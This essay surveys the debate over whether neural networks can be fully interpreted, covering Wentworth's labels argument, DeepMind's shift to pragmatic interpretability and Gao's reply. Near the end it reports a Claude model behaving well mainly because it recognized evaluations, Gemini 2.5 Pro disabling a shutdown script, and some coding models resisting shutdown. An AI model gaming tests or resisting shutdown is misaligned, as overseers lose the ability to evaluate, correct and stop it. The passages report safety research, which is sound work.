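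Another commenter imagined a chatbot that skilled programmers had written as ordinary code. It would contain a chess engine, an algebra package, a syllable counter for poems and a list of facts, including that penguins live in Antarctica. Changing that entry to Canada would put penguins into its poems about Canada and remove them from its poems about Antarctica. Editing a language model rarely has such consistent effects. Christensen and Smith's edit to GPT-2, for instance, changed the link between Tiger Woods and golf in only one direction.

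The commenter conceded that writing so much code by hand would be slow, and asked whether an algorithm could generate it. 1a3orn answered a similar suggestion by saying that a readable equivalent could exist and still be impossible to find. For example, a ReLU network can be rewritten as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. Each neuron is either on or off for a given input, so a tree that tests one neuron at a time can need up to 2ⁿ endpoints for n neurons, which is 65,536 for 16 neurons and about 10¹⁵⁴ for 512. Few people would find such a tree readable, and 1a3orn doubts that anyone could learn it directly from data.

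One participant replied that programmers had written rules by hand for judging chess positions, with reasonable success, until neural networks replaced those rules. But chess is a much smaller subject than everything people write about, so this shows only that handwritten rules can work on a narrow task.

### A diagram without its labels

Some people would prefer AI built from logic or probability because such models seem easier to read. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that the labels create most of this impression. His example is a standard diagram of what causes what:

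```
season → sprinkler → wet pavement → slippery pavement
season → rain      → wet pavement
```

The calculations that go with this diagram make no use of the words. The same diagram, with the same code, could describe something else:

```
season → room temperature → sleep → productivity
season → exercise         → sleep
```

For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world. If random strings replaced the words in a labeled diagram, its mathematical content would stay the same, but nobody would know what it was about. Labeling a node "tree" does not show that it represents trees, and neither does giving a neuron that name. He adds that our ignorance is at least obvious with neural networks, because they come without labels.

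In Ahmed's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 grouped a classifier's outputs correctly but misnamed them. It had recovered some of the structure but not what the outputs referred to in the world.

Byrnes thought Wentworth's point was true but his title too strong. If one model solves a problem with five unlabelled numbers and another needs 5,000, the first is easier to interpret, but if the counts are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is easy to interpret. Byrnes expects probabilistic models to become that large if anyone scales them up to general intelligence.

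A further objection is that interpretability also includes knowing how the parts produce the answer. The designer of a probabilistic model chooses the procedure that combines the evidence, so an analyst knows it from the start. Discovering that a neural network followed the same procedure would be a major finding, even if nobody could say what its variables stood for. Wentworth's argument is therefore right about labels, but probabilistic models still have a real advantage.

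### Restricting what gets built

In August 2025, Byrnes raised the matter again on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place. He asked whether a developer who wanted to avoid inscrutable matrices would write facts such as "tires are usually black" directly into the program. Including every such fact would make the program absurdly long, and Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common sense as rules, had failed. But if the program has to learn the facts, what it learns will be complicated even if the learning algorithm is simple, as GPT-3's was. Byrnes concluded that inscrutability looked inevitable.

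One participant answered that engineers make complex things secure by restricting how they build them, rather than building them by arbitrary methods and trying to secure them afterwards. It can be easy to prove that a carefully written program is safe, but extremely hard to prove almost anything important about an unknown program from the internet.

The participant's example was the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody had proved the conjecture, despite enormous efforts. A programmer therefore can't prove that a program that repeats the rule until it reaches 1 will stop for every starting number. If the programmer limits the program to 1,000 steps, it will always stop.

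Others objected that mathematicians had proved a good deal about the Collatz rule and had checked every starting number up to 2⁷¹. Byrnes suggested hidden backdoors as a better example, because programmers can easily avoid putting one in their own program but have difficulty ruling one out in somebody else's.

The argument requires a method of construction that rules out dangerous behaviour in advance, but it doesn't require every fact in the system to be readable. Nobody in the discussion had such a method that could produce a system as capable as GPT-3. Even weight-sparse training, a fairly modest restriction, makes models need far more compute to train and run.

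A less demanding restriction would be to keep an AI's picture of the world separate from its goals. Byrnes suggested this in his reply to 1a3orn. Some systems already have one component that predicts what will happen and another that scores how good the result would be. Even if both are unreadable, an analyst knows which one to examine to learn about the goals. A language model mixes the two functions in the same matrices. Several participants in 2025 thought Yudkowsky had probably hoped for something like this separation. They would accept an unreadable picture of the world if they could be confident about the goals.

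However, the goals must refer to things in the world, so they depend on the learned concepts. A goal of protecting humans is only as good as the system's concept of a human. Other mistaken beliefs about the world could matter too. A system that wrongly believed it was in a simulation might pursue a well-understood goal in very strange ways. Separating the parts would narrow the search, but part of the unreadable component would still need checking.

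### DeepMind changes its goal

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that the team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measures progress on concrete tests it calls proxy tasks. Nanda's expectations had already fallen by July, when he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he hoped detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be enough to muddle through, in combination with other safety methods.

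The team was disappointed that it and others had made so little progress towards full explanations. Dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, left errors that showed no sign of going away. Redundancy inside the networks made ablations hard to interpret. Models had also started to use tools and write long chains of reasoning, which most existing methods could not handle.

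The team's overall impression is that networks contain some readable structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. The team's successes came from the readable part. The virtual weights in Turner and colleagues' tiny model had a similar long tail.

Much of the evidence concerns sparse autoencoders, which the team had studied for most of 2024. It had mostly measured how accurately they rebuilt activations, and later admitted that it didn't know what a given error meant for their usefulness. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tested them on a practical problem, detecting harmful intent in users' requests that differed from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes, and the team made further basic research on them a lower priority.

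A probe beating readable features on familiar requests would have meant little, because a probe can subtract noise and so beat even a feature that matches the model's own concept exactly. But the team had wrongly predicted that readable features would do better on unfamiliar requests, where a probe's shortcuts might fail. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found several other uses that looked promising at first, such as spotting poor-quality datasets, but simple methods achieved similar results in each case.

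Sparse autoencoders did better when researchers didn't know what to look for. For example, researchers used them to discover that a model has features for whether it recognizes a person or place. Increasing or decreasing these features could make the model invent an answer or say that it didn't know.

The team's main example of its new approach comes from Anthropic, and Nanda (2025) also used it in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. When Anthropic ran its existing safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Researchers then subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from its activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They calculated the direction from one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

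The team got this result without explaining any weight matrix. It isn't conclusive, because the direction might also contain something that causes bad behaviour directly. The team doubts this but says researchers should check for it. The result supports Yudkowsky's claim that knowing isn't enough, since it revealed a problem in the model without fixing it.

In another case, the team investigated a model's behavior without using its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Other researchers found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every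 model.

The essay includes the question "Aren't you just giving up?" The team answers that, technically, it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but it wants other researchers to keep trying, as one approach among several.

### The case for still trying

Leo Gao, who led the weight-sparse work at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares practical methods to finding a bug by making a program print a few values at a time. Each test gives a little information, and the programmer can easily form a false picture. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger, which shows the program's whole state and exposes unnoticed wrong assumptions. He also thinks full understanding would give researchers some warning before a safety method stopped working, because they would know why it had worked.

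As evidence of progress, Gao compares his group's circuits with the one researchers found in 2022 for the sentence about John and Mary. The 2022 circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the MLPs. His group's sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the older circuit came from an existing model and the newer ones come from models trained to be readable. Gao acknowledges this difference, and also that randomly chosen neurons in his models are much less readable than those in the published circuits. His next goal is a readable model on the level of GPT-1, the 2018 predecessor of GPT-2.

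A commenter on Gao's essay linked the dispute to Yudkowsky's point about detectors. Practical methods mostly produce a signal, such as a probe's score, and developers will be tempted to train against it. Doing so tends to make the behaviour it measures harder to detect. Someone who understood the cause of the bad behaviour could correct it directly, which might reduce this problem. No one has yet shown this in a large model, so it is a reason to want full understanding, not evidence that it is achievable.

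Other critics object to how DeepMind wants to measure progress. One reply to its essay argues that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, so a field that demands quick results may miss its most important discoveries. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that interpretability has extra overhead but must compete with methods that never look inside the model, so the research that survives will be whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. DeepMind's team accepts some of the first objection and agrees that part of the field should follow its curiosity. It would answer the second with its own experience of sparse autoencoders, where a measure meant to track understanding improved for months without the team learning much from it.

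*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both essays, says that each side is right about something important but misses something. It credits DeepMind with seeing that research has to be tested against what models do. Goodfire is more confident than either side, and its *on optimism for interpretability* rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box. Cammarata's essay later took that position further. But Goodfire's business is understanding AI models, so it has a commercial interest in being optimistic.

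DeepMind and Gao also disagree about what future AI will look like. DeepMind's team thinks that if dangerous systems arrive soon, they will probably resemble current language models, so methods that work now have a fair chance of working then. Gao expects general AI to be very different. In that case, a direction calculated from two prompts may be of little use, and knowing why a method works would matter more.
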